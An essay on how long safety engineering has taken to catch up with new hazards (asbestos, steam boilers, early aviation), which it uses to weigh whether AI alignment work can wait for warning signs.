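# How long safety engineering takes to catch up with a new hazard, and whether AI alignment work can wait for warning signs

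## What the delay is and how to date it

A safety lag is the time from when informed people could know that a technology was dangerous to when they had begun to bring the danger under control. Steam boilers, aircraft, medicines, X-rays and computer-controlled machines all went through such a period. Knowing how long it lasted can help us judge how many years people will need to make a technology safe once a hazard becomes apparent, and whether work on a future hazard can wait until then. Hazard here means a property of a technology that can cause serious harm, whether or not it has yet done so. Asbestos was a hazard when Canadian miners began to dig it in 1879, before anyone had fallen ill.

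People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether alignment work can wait for warning signs. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Developers do not write out a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. They train it, adjusting it automatically over a vast number of examples and trials until it performs well, but they cannot be certain from its performance in training what it will do elsewhere. Deferral is the policy of postponing most alignment work until warning signs show what the problem looks like. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, described and attacked an early form of deferral. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, seemed so distant to many researchers that they saw no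 useful alignment work to do yet. Yudkowsky wrote that they were, in practice, proposing to wait for some unspecified event that would prompt everyone to start.

### Four dates and one invented history

A hazard's history has four milestones. The evident date is when informed people could first know that the hazard was real. The first binding rule is the first law or enforceable standard aimed at the hazard, whether or not it worked. The first effective measure is the first change in design, practice or law after which the rate of harm measurably fell. An industry reaches mature practice when it has agreed design rules, independent inspection, routine investigation of failures, and a rate of harm that stays low.

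Suppose a company starts selling gas bath heaters in 1900. In 1904 a chemist shows in a trade journal that the burner fills a closed room with carbon monoxide. In 1909 a coroner records the first deaths. Parliament makes flues compulsory in 1915 but appoints no inspectors, and householders stuff the flues with rags to keep out the draught. In 1926 the manufacturers add a valve that cuts off the gas when the air turns bad, and deaths per heater start to fall. By 1950 the trade has a common design code, inspectors check the fitters' work, and somebody investigates every death.

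| Later milestone | Years from the chemist's warning (1904) | Years from the first recorded deaths (1909) |
|---|---|---|
| First binding rule (1915) | 11 | 6 |
| First effective measure (1926) | 22 | 17 |
| Mature practice (1950) | 46 | 41 |

A delay is meaningful only if the events that mark its start and end are both specified. For heaters, the law arrived within six years, but safety took forty-six. Comparing the six years for heaters with forty-six years for some other device would not show that heaters were better managed, because the two figures could measure different kinds of delay.

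### Why the evident date is a range

In practice, the first date is usually the hardest to establish. Asbestos is a good case to learn from because its record is long and others have already studied it. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), starts with Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories. In 1898 Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs, and that a medical inspector's microscope examination had found sharp, glass-like particles in the dust. The next year Montague Murray, a London hospital doctor, saw a 33-year-old patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906. That same year, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile works.

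The British inquiry left asbestos disease off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody checked the patient's story about the nine others. Factory officials looked again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to act on. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930, a British government study found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of the workers it examined who had spent 20 years or more in the trade. Regulations followed in 1931.

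Britain made a rule 33 years after Deane's report, 25 years after the deaths and testimony of 1906, and one year after the 1930 study. Counting from 1930 is too generous to the government. Gee and Greenberg point out that officials could have surveyed the workers decades earlier with the methods they had, and counting from 1930 leaves out this failure to look, which was a large part of the delay. Counting from Deane's report may be too harsh, because a paragraph in an inspector's report is far from proof.

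It is fairest to give the evident date as a range, from the first credible warning to the first documented serious harm. For asbestos, that range is 1898 to 1906. A warning is credible if it rested on observations or experiments that a competent person of the time could have checked. Deane's 1898 warning qualifies because it appeared in annual reports that circulated widely among policymakers, and nobody refuted it. If a technology kills people before anyone has warned of the danger, the range is a single date.

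Hindsight can still distort the early end of a range, so that end deserves more doubt than the late one. The European Environment Agency asked its contributors to date the "first credible scientific 'early warning'" of each hazard and to judge by the thinking of the time. It put the first warnings at 1896 for radiation and 1974 for CFCs, the spray-can and refrigerant gases that destroy ozone, though it granted that some people would find earlier clues about CFCs. All fourteen hazards in its collection turned out to be real. The agency invited examples of false alarms but judged none of them sound enough to print. A historian who knows how the story ended will look for the person who was right, and may never notice equally confident warnings that proved false.

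### A law is not the same as safety

The British regulations of 1931 were the first in the world to control asbestos dust. The authorities brought two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968. The rules covered parts of the manufacturing process but not the people who cut and fitted the finished material, whose exposure was often worse. In a 1964 study, the American physician Irving Selikoff examined 392 insulation workers with 20 years or more of exposure and found asbestosis in 339 of them. Britain tightened its rules in 1969 with a limit on fibres in factory air, but the officials who set the limit ignored cancer. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later told an official inquiry that one worker in ten would get asbestosis at that level.

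A first binding rule is therefore easy to date but weak evidence, because it shows only that a government had noticed the hazard. The first effective measure is better evidence, and it need not come from a government. In the invented history above, the manufacturers' valve saved lives that the flue law did not. But an effective measure can be identified only if somebody collected statistics, and even then a fall in harm after a change does not prove that the change caused it. Mature practice is the most informative milestone but also the vaguest. Its four parts seldom arrive together, so any single year given for it is a judgement.

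### Counts and rates

About 7,300 people died on British roads in 1930. *Wheels of change*, an undated Tes article, compares that figure with about 3,500 deaths at the time of writing, when there were 20 times as many cars. Deaths had roughly halved, while deaths per car had fallen by a factor of about 40. By this second measure, roads can become safer even as total deaths rise, for example if deaths double while the number of cars grows fivefold.

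A trend in harm means little, then, until someone divides the harm by exposure, such as trips, miles, doses or hours of use. Cars are easy to count, but deaths per mile driven would be a better figure than deaths per car, because cars kill people only when they are used. Slow diseases need a further correction. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, appears on average about 40 years after first exposure, and British deaths from asbestos cancers were still rising in the 1990s although asbestos imports into the European Union had peaked in the mid-1970s. The number of deaths in a given year is therefore a poor measure of whether that year's dust controls were working. To measure that, researchers have to group victims by when they were exposed, which means waiting for the disease to appear.

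For AI, the usage data needed to turn incident counts into rates is mostly missing. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tried to calculate rates using counts from the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection that held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. For self-driving cars, it used the miles that companies report to California's motor vehicle department. For deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people, it had no measure that direct, so it estimated use from the number of programmers who had bookmarked the main open-source tools. It also had to correct for reports that arrive days to months after the event, and for bursts of public attention that increase reports without any change in the danger.

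Incident databases rely on media coverage, so they miss what nobody reports and over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes of its own data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf, has a single research site as its largest source and contains few reports of safeguards that held. A rise in recorded AI incidents may reflect wider use or more eager reporting as easily as more dangerous systems.

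### Warning signs, warning shots and fire alarms

Writers on AI use several terms for the events that make people take a hazard seriously, and, as AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) notes, they use them inconsistently. The broadest is warning sign: an event or finding that raises informed concern about a hazard, with or without harm. A laboratory result can be one. A warning shot is a warning sign in the form of an actual incident, serious enough to alarm people but not beyond repair. (Some authors keep the term for global catastrophes, a much higher bar.)

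The size of the public reaction to an event is only loosely related to the harm it did. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the harm was too small to measure, but no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades. The cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, hurt nobody and had little to do with genetically modified crops, yet AI Impacts lists it among the events behind a sharp rise in European opposition to them. Other causes may also have contributed to these reactions. American utilities had cancelled many planned reactors before 1979, and Britain's mad cow crisis fell in the same years as Dolly.

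Yudkowsky's term "fire alarm" describes something else, a signal that creates "common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable". His essay starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's interpretation is that each person was afraid of looking foolish and took the others' calm as a reason to stay calm. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argued that there would never be such an alarm for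 AI, because people would be able to dispute every sign until very near the end.

Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that even fires have fire alarms of this kind. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, but the person sitting among actors stayed put. Grace thinks people usually respond to danger as evidence slowly accumulates, discussion grows, and a few individuals speak up early despite the embarrassment.

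The asbestos record partly supports each of them. Evidence accumulated for eighty years and the rules tightened gradually, much as Grace would expect. Then in 1982 a British television channel broadcast *Alice, a Fight for Life*, a two-hour film about a woman of 47 who had contracted mesothelioma after a few months' work in an asbestos plant. Experts had accepted since 1964 that asbestos caused the disease, and the film added little to what they knew. But it aired at peak viewing time, and ministers could no longer assume the public was unaware of the danger. Within two years of the broadcast, the government had introduced licensing and stricter limits.

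### The Collingridge dilemma

Dating a hazard from the first warning would be harsh if nobody could have acted on the warning. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this is normally the case. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them and must be able to change it, but both are seldom true at once. Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is plain, other technologies and businesses have been built around the technology, so changing it means changing them too.

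*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. On this account, anyone in 1908 could have changed the design and use of cars with little trouble, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of leaded petrol. Most of the need for change was not yet visible, but the parliamentary record shows that some of it was. In July 1908 members of Parliament were complaining about dust and broken road surfaces, and one of them also asked the government to refuse registration to any new car capable of more than 20 miles an hour (Hansard, 1908). Such a rule would have been easy to introduce then and would presumably have prevented many of the road deaths of 1930.

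In the book, Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct: keep several options open, build many small units instead of a few huge ones, and choose designs that tolerate error. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that many who cite the dilemma stop at the conclusion that control is hopeless, which Collingridge did not draw. Croy objects to Collingridge's advice because flexibility costs money, and someone who can predict nothing about the coming mistakes cannot tell how much of it to buy. Croy thinks that for most technologies, our position is somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that prediction improves gradually.

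Later experience supports the milder reading. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that industrial democracies have managed many new technologies well since the 1970s, often because the technologies caused harm in familiar ways, such as through smoke or toxic waste. Regulators usually started late and then caught up. The article counts catching up as success only where the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. It also lists the kinds of risk that have been managed less well, including those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI well.

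AI policy faces a version of this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Those who favour deferral accept the second risk to avoid the first. They are counting on the warning coming while the systems are still easy to change, and on the repair taking less time than the danger takes to grow.

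## Steam boilers: from the first steamboat explosions to the ASME code

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat on the Hudson in 1807. Nine years later, on 9 June 1816, one end of a boiler blew off aboard the *Washington* during a trial run near Marietta, Ohio, and scalding water struck nearly the whole crew. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes this as the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a national set of rules for building boilers in 1915, 99 years after the explosion.

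This delay is easier to measure than the one for asbestos. A boiler kills at once and in public, so nobody has to wait decades to count the victims. Economists have also estimated how many miles people travelled on the boats, which turns a list of disasters into a rate. (Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies software accidents, later used boilers as a parallel for computer-controlled machines.)

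### Why boilers burst

A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam, and its shell has to withstand the steam's pressure. In a long cylinder, the stress in the metal equals the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the wall thickness. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the usual boiler on the Mississippi and its tributaries as a wrought-iron cylinder 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. At a pressure of 110 pounds per square inch (psi), the stress is 110 × 42 ÷ 0.5, or 9,240 psi. Good wrought iron could bear roughly five times as much when cold.

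That margin could disappear in several ways. An engineer might tamper with the safety valve to win a race, raising the stress in proportion to the pressure. Corrosion that removed half the wall's thickness would double the stress in the rest. Poor iron or a weak row of rivets could fail at a load that sound plate would carry.

Low water was a less obvious danger. Water carries heat away from the boiler plates about as fast as the fire supplies it. If the level drops too far, the fire softens the exposed metal, which then gives way at a pressure it would normally hold. Early boiler pumps ran off the main drive shaft and stopped whenever the boat did, but crews kept up steam at the dock to save time. Langlois and colleagues say this is why most explosions happened at or near docks.

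A torn boiler does far more damage than a leaking pipe because of the water in it. In a boiler at 110 psi, the pressure keeps water liquid at about 170°C. When the shell tears, the pressure drops and about a seventh of the water turns to steam almost at once, expanding more than a thousandfold.

Most people who ran boilers in the 1820s had other explanations for why they exploded. Some thought that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Others thought that fresh water let into a hot boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure. An engineer who believed this would have been afraid to refill a boiler that was running dry. Western steamboat men also believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler, which made a slow rise seem harmless.

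The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors, tested these ideas between 1831 and 1836. In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* had blown up at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. That May Congress told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to report on a remedy. The Institute independently took up the problem the same month, but its committee decided it could not afford experiments. In August Ingham read about the committee's work in a newspaper and offered to pay for them. Alexander Dallas Bache, the scientist in charge, asked for about $1,500. According to Invention & Technology, the federal government had never before advanced money for private research.

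Bache's team built a glass boiler 14 inches long, with brass ends, and an iron one three feet long inside a brick furnace. When they let water into a hot boiler, the pressure fell, and adding more water lowered it further. They also found that the water did not break up into hydrogen and oxygen. In an abandoned quarry, they raised the steam pressure in a boiler gradually until it burst, showing that a sudden surge was not necessary for a boiler to burst. French law required steamboat boilers to have soft alloy plugs, which were supposed to melt when the boiler grew too hot and either sound an alarm or release the steam. The team found that steam pressure forced some of the metals out of the alloy, making the plugs unreliable. A second team, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure how iron and copper lose strength with heat.

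In reports to Congress in 1836 and 1837, the Institute recommended inspection, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. The study appeared in the Institute's own journal, but only 500 other copies were printed. Most steamboat engineers did not know of it until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

### Twenty-two years without a federal law

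Ignorance about causes explains only part of the delay. In 1817, a year after the *Washington* exploded, Philadelphia's city council asked a panel to investigate the safety of boats at its wharves. The panel could not decide why boilers burst, but it still proposed two of the main precautions: that every boat carry two safety valves, one of them locked against tampering, and that boilers be tested much as gunmakers tested barrels. The city forwarded the proposals to the state legislature, which ignored them. Neither precaution was mandatory until Congress put both into law in 1852, 35 years after the panel proposed them.

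Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, and Louisiana, Kentucky and several other states followed. These laws achieved very little because the boats crossed state lines. Congress had clearer authority after 1824, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Gibbons v. Ogden* that it could regulate trade between states. That year the House discussed banning high-pressure engines on steamboats, and in 1832 a bill proposed federal inspections and a ban on building up steam at a stop without enough water in the boiler. Neither proposal passed. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) lists the obstacles as owners' opposition, disagreement about what caused explosions and, most seriously, doubts about whether Congress could interfere with private property. Voulgaris, in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, cites an 1832 Senate committee that thought Congress should not decide between high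 and low pressure. The committee's report still proposed federal inspectors.

In January 1838 the Senate passed a steamboat safety bill, but the House would not take it up. On 21 April the boilers of the *Oronoko* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 100 people. Four days later the *Moselle*, reputedly the fastest boat on the river, blew up just outside Cincinnati in front of a crowd. Counts of the *Moselle*'s dead range from 81 in White's *Blood and Steam* (2019) to 151 in Langlois and colleagues. The House relented, and the bill became law on 7 July.

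The Act of 1838 required federal judges to appoint inspectors, who had to inspect boilers twice a year, but it did not specify what they should look for. Their only pay was $5 per inspection from the boat's owner, so a strict inspector could expect to lose customers. Many inspections were careless and some were fraudulent. Even a careful inspection of the outside of a boiler could not show whether the iron would hold. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, in order to deter owners, but few victims sued, partly because owners often had too little money to be worth suing.

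In 1852 Congress tried again.

| | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid for inspection | The boat's owner, $5 a time | The federal government |
| Boiler inspection | Twice a year, with no criteria | Yearly hydrostatic test at one and a half times working pressure |
| Highest working pressure | No limit | 110 psi |
| Engineers | Owners had to hire competent ones | Inspectors licensed them |
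| Explosion as evidence of negligence | Yes | No |

In a hydrostatic test, the inspector fills the boiler completely with cold water and pumps up the pressure. Cold water barely compresses and does not flash into steam, so a weak boiler leaks or cracks without blowing apart. A boiler meant to work at 110 psi had to survive a test at 165 psi. The new Act also required a locked safety valve, an adequate supply of feed water, and iron plates stamped with their quality. Western owners had asked for changes to the inspection system, partly because they wanted the government to pay for it.

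The second law had gaps too. It covered only passenger boats, and it set up nine supervising inspectors with no one in charge of them. Voulgaris quotes an official's complaint in 1855 about "a body with nine heads". The Treasury also spent years promoting the Evans Patent Safety Guard, which relied on a melting alloy to warn of an overheated boiler (Bernhardt, 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*). Hundreds of boats carried one by 1855, but it apparently did not work well and the engineers hated it. Their resistance had ended its use by the early 1860s.

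### Did the laws make steamboats safer?

The standard account is historian John Burke's 1966 article, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*. As Langlois and colleagues summarise it, Burke held that unregulated steamboating had failed. Deaths mounted (one estimate is 3,270 nationwide between 1816 and 1848), the public protested, informed engineers and scientists joined in, and the country slowly stopped believing that owners' self-interest was enough protection.

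Langlois and colleagues, who are economists, asked whether the unregulated system was failing. They took new counts of explosions and deaths on the western rivers from Denault's doctoral thesis and divided them by estimates of the distance that passengers and crew travelled. Traffic grew from about 50 million person-miles in 1825 to nearly 2.8 billion in 1860. The averages below come from their yearly figures per million person-miles.

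| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | 54 | 390 |
| 1831–1838 | 20 | 208 |
| 1839–1852 | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

The explosion rate had fallen by more than 80% before the Act of 1852 took effect. Newspaper readers had no way to notice this, because annual deaths from explosions on these rivers rose from about 30 in 1825 to about 240 in 1852, even as the risk per mile travelled fell by four fifths. Langlois and colleagues compare the boats with American cars of the mid-1920s, which killed about 180 people per billion vehicle-miles. The units do not quite match, but a steamboat passenger's risk from boilers around 1850 was of the same order as the risk those motorists faced.

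Most of the early improvement seems to have come from small changes by people whose names nobody recorded. Shops machined shafts more exactly, and builders altered boilers so that a crew could clean them in three hours instead of six. Shortly before 1852, many boats also got a "doctor" pump, which kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat was docked. The economists add that boats had fewer part-owners over time, and that an owner with a larger stake has more reason to supervise the crew. This suggestion is weaker, because the share of boats with five or more owners rose from 24% in 1830 to 32% in 1840 before falling to 14% in 1860.

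To separate the laws from the trend, they used a regression, a method that estimates how much each of several factors matters when the others stay the same. Their main equation is:

ln(explosions per million person-miles) = −18.857 − 0.176 × year + 1.747 × ln(age of fleet) + 4.129 × ln(people per boat) − 1.049 × law

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, the people-per-boat term is a weighted average load, and "law" is 0 up to 1852 and 1 from 1853. The coefficients can be converted to percentages because the equation uses logarithms. With fleet age and crowding held constant, the explosion rate fell about 16% a year, and from 1853 it was a further 65% below that trend. The same method gives an 83% drop in deaths. Both effects of the 1852 law are significant at the 1% level, so chance alone would rarely produce estimates this large. More crowded boats exploded more often, and the age of the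 fleet made no clear difference.

Langlois and colleagues also tested a variable for the Act of 1838, but it was never significant, so they left it out and did not print the result. Their yearly figures still give some reason to think the Act had an effect. There were 47 explosions in the four years up to and including 1838 and 30 in the next four, although passenger travel rose by half. The rate per mile fell by 57%, compared with 65% between the four years before 1853 and the four years after. The general trend may account for the whole decline after 1838. But with so few years of data, failing to detect an effect is weak evidence that there was none. Even if the Act was useless as an inspection law, it could have alarmed some owners into taking more care.

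The evidence that the 1852 Act reduced explosions is stronger. There were 103 explosions on the western rivers between 1845 and 1852, and 47 in the following eight years, even though travel rose by about 70%. The economists also tested other dates for the drop, and found no effect at 1848 or 1850 and a weaker one at 1854 or 1856. They then used the relationships that held before inspection began to project what would have happened without it.

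| Year | Actual explosions per billion person-miles | Projected without the new law |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| 1854 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| 1855 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 1856 | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 1857 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 1858 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 1859 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 1860 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

Over the eight years, the actual rates averaged about 63% below those projected without the law. The gap narrowed from 77% in 1853 to 42% in 1860 as the projected rate kept falling. Even in 1860, though, the boats would have been less safe without the law than they actually were in 1853. On these figures, the Act achieved a level of safety at least seven years before the industry might eventually have reached it by itself.

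The paper is a first draft with several apparent errors. It gives the same passenger mileage for 1828 and 1830, although the fleet had grown by more than a quarter, and two of its tables disagree slightly about the explosion rates of 1854 and 1856. Its test of whether the same equation fits the years before and after the law has a minus sign where there should be a plus. Correcting this lowers the statistic from 5.31 to about 3.9, still above the threshold of 2.71. The small sample is a more serious problem. The paper has 36 yearly observations, only eight of them after the law, some of which rest on three or four explosions. Better pumps, clearer glass gauges and the patent office's 10,000 copies all arrived within a few years of the Act, and no statistical method can fully separate their effects from the Act's with so little data.

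Langlois and colleagues conclude that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation did. They do not test this, and their results, if anything, suggest the opposite. The steep early decline began before the Franklin Institute had reported, its findings took more than a decade to affect practice on the rivers, and the clearest improvement followed a law. Their results do weaken Burke's picture of a system out of control. Burke's defenders can reply that the law worked once it was backed by proper tests, and that the drop of 1853 could have come decades earlier.

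The explosion rates also don't explain why Congress acted when it did. White attributes the timing to fear. He argues that boilers were frightening because they killed suddenly and at random, and that Americans accepted regulation of this one danger without changing their minds about regulation in general. This fits the timing better than Burke's account of a gradual change in attitudes. The rate of explosions in 1838 was about the same as five years earlier, but members of Congress had the recent explosion of the *Moselle* in mind. When Congress acted again in 1852, the rate was only a third as high as in 1838.

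### What insurers did that the state did not

On 27 April 1865, three of the four boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi above Memphis. The boat had room for 376 passengers but was carrying more than 2,000, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. More than 1,500 people died in what remains the worst maritime disaster in American history. According to ASME's *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History*, the captain was short of money and eager for the government's fare, and would not wait three or four days for a new boiler. Workmen instead covered the leak with a riveted patch that was thinner than the boiler wall around it.

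The Act of 1852 covered the *Sultana* because it was a passenger boat, but yearly tests could not catch a bad repair made two days before the explosion. ASME's account adds that water probably spilled onto red-hot iron and turned to steam with explosive force, which is very close to the theory that Bache's team had rejected thirty years earlier. The country was busy with the end of the war and Lincoln's murder, and Congress took six years to put the nine inspectors under a single head and extend the law to freight boats and tugs. It had passed the Act of 1838 within three months of the *Moselle* explosion, which killed perhaps a tenth as many people.

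Private business moved faster. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, inspected and insured boilers and gave owners a financial reason to take part. It also changed inspectors' incentives. In 1838 inspectors were paid fees by the owners they were supposed to police. After 1852 federal inspectors no longer depended on the owners, but neither they nor the government had to pay when a boiler they had passed blew up. An insurer did, so it had good reason to employ inspectors who would find defects.

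Insurers also worked in factories, mills and basements, where federal law did not apply. From 1879 Hartford supervised the construction and installation of boilers. In 1888 it drew up design standards, and the boiler makers' own association adopted them the next year, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. This gave the trade a common specification a quarter of a century before ASME's.

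But insurance was voluntary, and the hazard was growing. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* counts 159 boiler explosions in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the following decade. The United States had about 100,000 boilers by 1890, so on average at least one in 500 exploded each year. Operating pressures were also rising, from 30 psi in a typical engine in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890. Nobody seems to have compared insured boilers with uninsured ones, so the insurers' contribution to safety remains a plausible guess. The state could not have made the comparison either. As late as 1907, the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act To Require Boiler Insurance Companies To Make A Detailed Return* was still only proposing that insurers send their inspection results to the police.

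Britain relied on private inspection for even longer. Mill owners and engineers in Manchester formed an association in 1854 to inspect members' boilers, and insurance companies soon followed. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 made owners report explosions and let the Board of Trade investigate them, but it did not require anyone to inspect a boiler beforehand. Parliament did not make examination of factory boilers compulsory until an Act of 1901. The main history of this slower route is Peter Bartrip's 1980 study of stationary boilers in Britain, which Langlois and colleagues describe as similar to Burke's work.

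### Brockton, Massachusetts and the code

ASME began in 1880 as a place for machine builders to exchange technical knowledge, and at first it had no plan to regulate boilers. In 1884 it issued a code for conducting boiler trials. It did not start writing rules for building boilers until 1911, after two explosions in Massachusetts shoe factories.

On the morning of 20 March 1905, the engineer at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton connected an old reserve boiler to help heat the building. He distrusted the boiler and used it as little as he could. The plant manager telephoned to ask about a humming in the radiators, and an assistant told him all was well. Less than five minutes later the boiler burst and shot up through four wooden floors that workers had soaked in oil to keep down dust. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which state inspectors later founded, puts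 the toll at 58 dead and 150 injured. (Some ASME pages date the explosion to 10 March, but *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published a month afterward in the Hartford company's journal, The Locomotive, confirms the 20th.) Another shoe factory blew up in Lynn the following year, and the governor demanded action in an inaugural address.

The rules that followed seem to have come from Massachusetts rather than ASME. ASME's *Engineering History* says that the state set up the Board of Boiler Rules and that the board published its boiler laws in 1908, and state records support this. The Massachusetts General Court's *An Act Relative To The Operation And Inspection Of Steam Boilers* (1908) is among that year's statutes, so the 1909 date that ASME gives elsewhere is a year late. In November 2008 the governor congratulated the board on its centenary. *The True Harnessing of Steam* instead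 credits ASME with assembling the five-member board. The confusion may have arisen because John Stevens, a consulting engineer, sat on the Massachusetts board and then chaired ASME's committee.

Ohio drafted its own law in 1911. A boiler maker who sold across state lines now had to satisfy each state separately, and one trade official remembered seeing a boiler with 22 different stamps. Manufacturers who disliked regulation now had a reason to want a single set of rules. ASME's president, Edward Meier, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a code the same year. The committee that wrote it included two boiler makers, a steel producer, two professors and an engineer from the insurance business.

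The ASME code met some opposition. Railway managers wanted separate rules for locomotives, and some boiler makers objected to pressure limits. John Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler trade, accused ASME of underhand dealing and trying to sabotage his company.

The code has 1914 in its title, so many accounts use that date, but ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology* dates the first issue, a book of 114 small pages, to the spring of 1915. ASME is a private society and could not force anyone to obey the code, so it became law one state at a time. In December 1919 a group of chief inspectors founded the National Board to enforce it uniformly, so a boiler that passed in one state could then pass in the next.

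### The length of the lag

The evident date for American steamboats is a single year, 1816, because a boiler explosion on the *Washington* killed people before anyone is known to have warned of the danger on American boats. A stricter count might start in 1803, when one of Richard Trevithick's high-pressure boilers burst at Greenwich, England, and killed several men. That would add 13 years to every figure below.

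| Later milestone | Date | Years from 1816 |
|---|---|---|
| First binding rule, in one state (Alabama) | 1826 | 10 |
| First national binding rule | 1838 | 22 |
| First effective measure | 1852 | 36 |
| Mature practice, boilers on land | 1915–1919 | 99–103 |

The third row depends on how much weight one gives the regression. The explosion rate fell unevenly over the whole period through many small, undated improvements. The 1852 change is the earliest one followed by a measurable drop that is hard to attribute to this trend.

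The last row is more of a judgement. It marks the years when the United States had agreed design rules and a national body of inspectors to apply them. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code "outstanding", but it is assessing its own work and gives no rate. Some states also took much longer than others to act, and South Carolina had no boiler law until 2005. Its legislators had failed to pass 19 bills over 30 years. Supporters had no accident statistics to show them, because without a law nobody had to report an explosion. While the twentieth bill was before the legislature, a boiler in Columbia exploded and killed its operator, Tommy Jarvis. His family called the governor's office the night before the veto deadline, and the governor let the bill become law without signing it.

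## Aviation: from the first fatal crash to routine safety

On 17 September 1908 Orville Wright took Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge for a flight at Fort Myer, Virginia, to demonstrate the plane to the US Army. A propeller cracked and struck a wire that braced the tail, and the plane dived into the ground. Selfridge died that evening, becoming the first person killed in the crash of a powered aircraft.

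The danger of flying was already known. Otto Lilienthal, the most famous glider pilot of his day, had died of a broken neck in 1896. Counting from his death would add 12 years to the overall figures below, but 1908 is a fairer starting point for an industry that would carry paying passengers.

### An industry that asked for rules

Connecticut passed the first state law on flying in 1911, but Congress did not regulate civil flying until 1926. The most regular flying in the country between those years was the Post Office's airmail service, which began in 1918. Its pilots at first flew open-cockpit biplanes and found their way by following railway lines and rivers. More than 30 of them had died by 1927, when private contractors took over the last routes. In most states, anyone could buy a surplus army trainer and sell rides from a field without a licence or an inspection.

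President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. It made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft as airworthy, investigating accidents and running navigation aids. The businesses themselves had pushed for this, according to FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, because they expected uncertified pilots and uninspected planes to cause disasters. (The FAA is the Federal Aviation Administration, today's American regulator, which some people propose as a model for regulating AI.)

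Many steamboat owners had fought regulation, and the aviation industry probably differed because its customers had alternatives. Travellers on the western rivers in the 1830s had few better ways to go, but in 1926 anyone afraid of flying could take a train. A stunt flyer's crash frightened people away from careful airlines too, and those airlines had no easy way to prove they were different until they could get a federal licence. National rules also spared manufacturers from dealing with different laws in each state, which was the reason many boiler makers had accepted a common code. The industry gained government support as well, since U.S. Congress' *Air Commerce Act* (1926) made it the Secretary's duty to "foster air commerce", partly by encouraging airports and airways.

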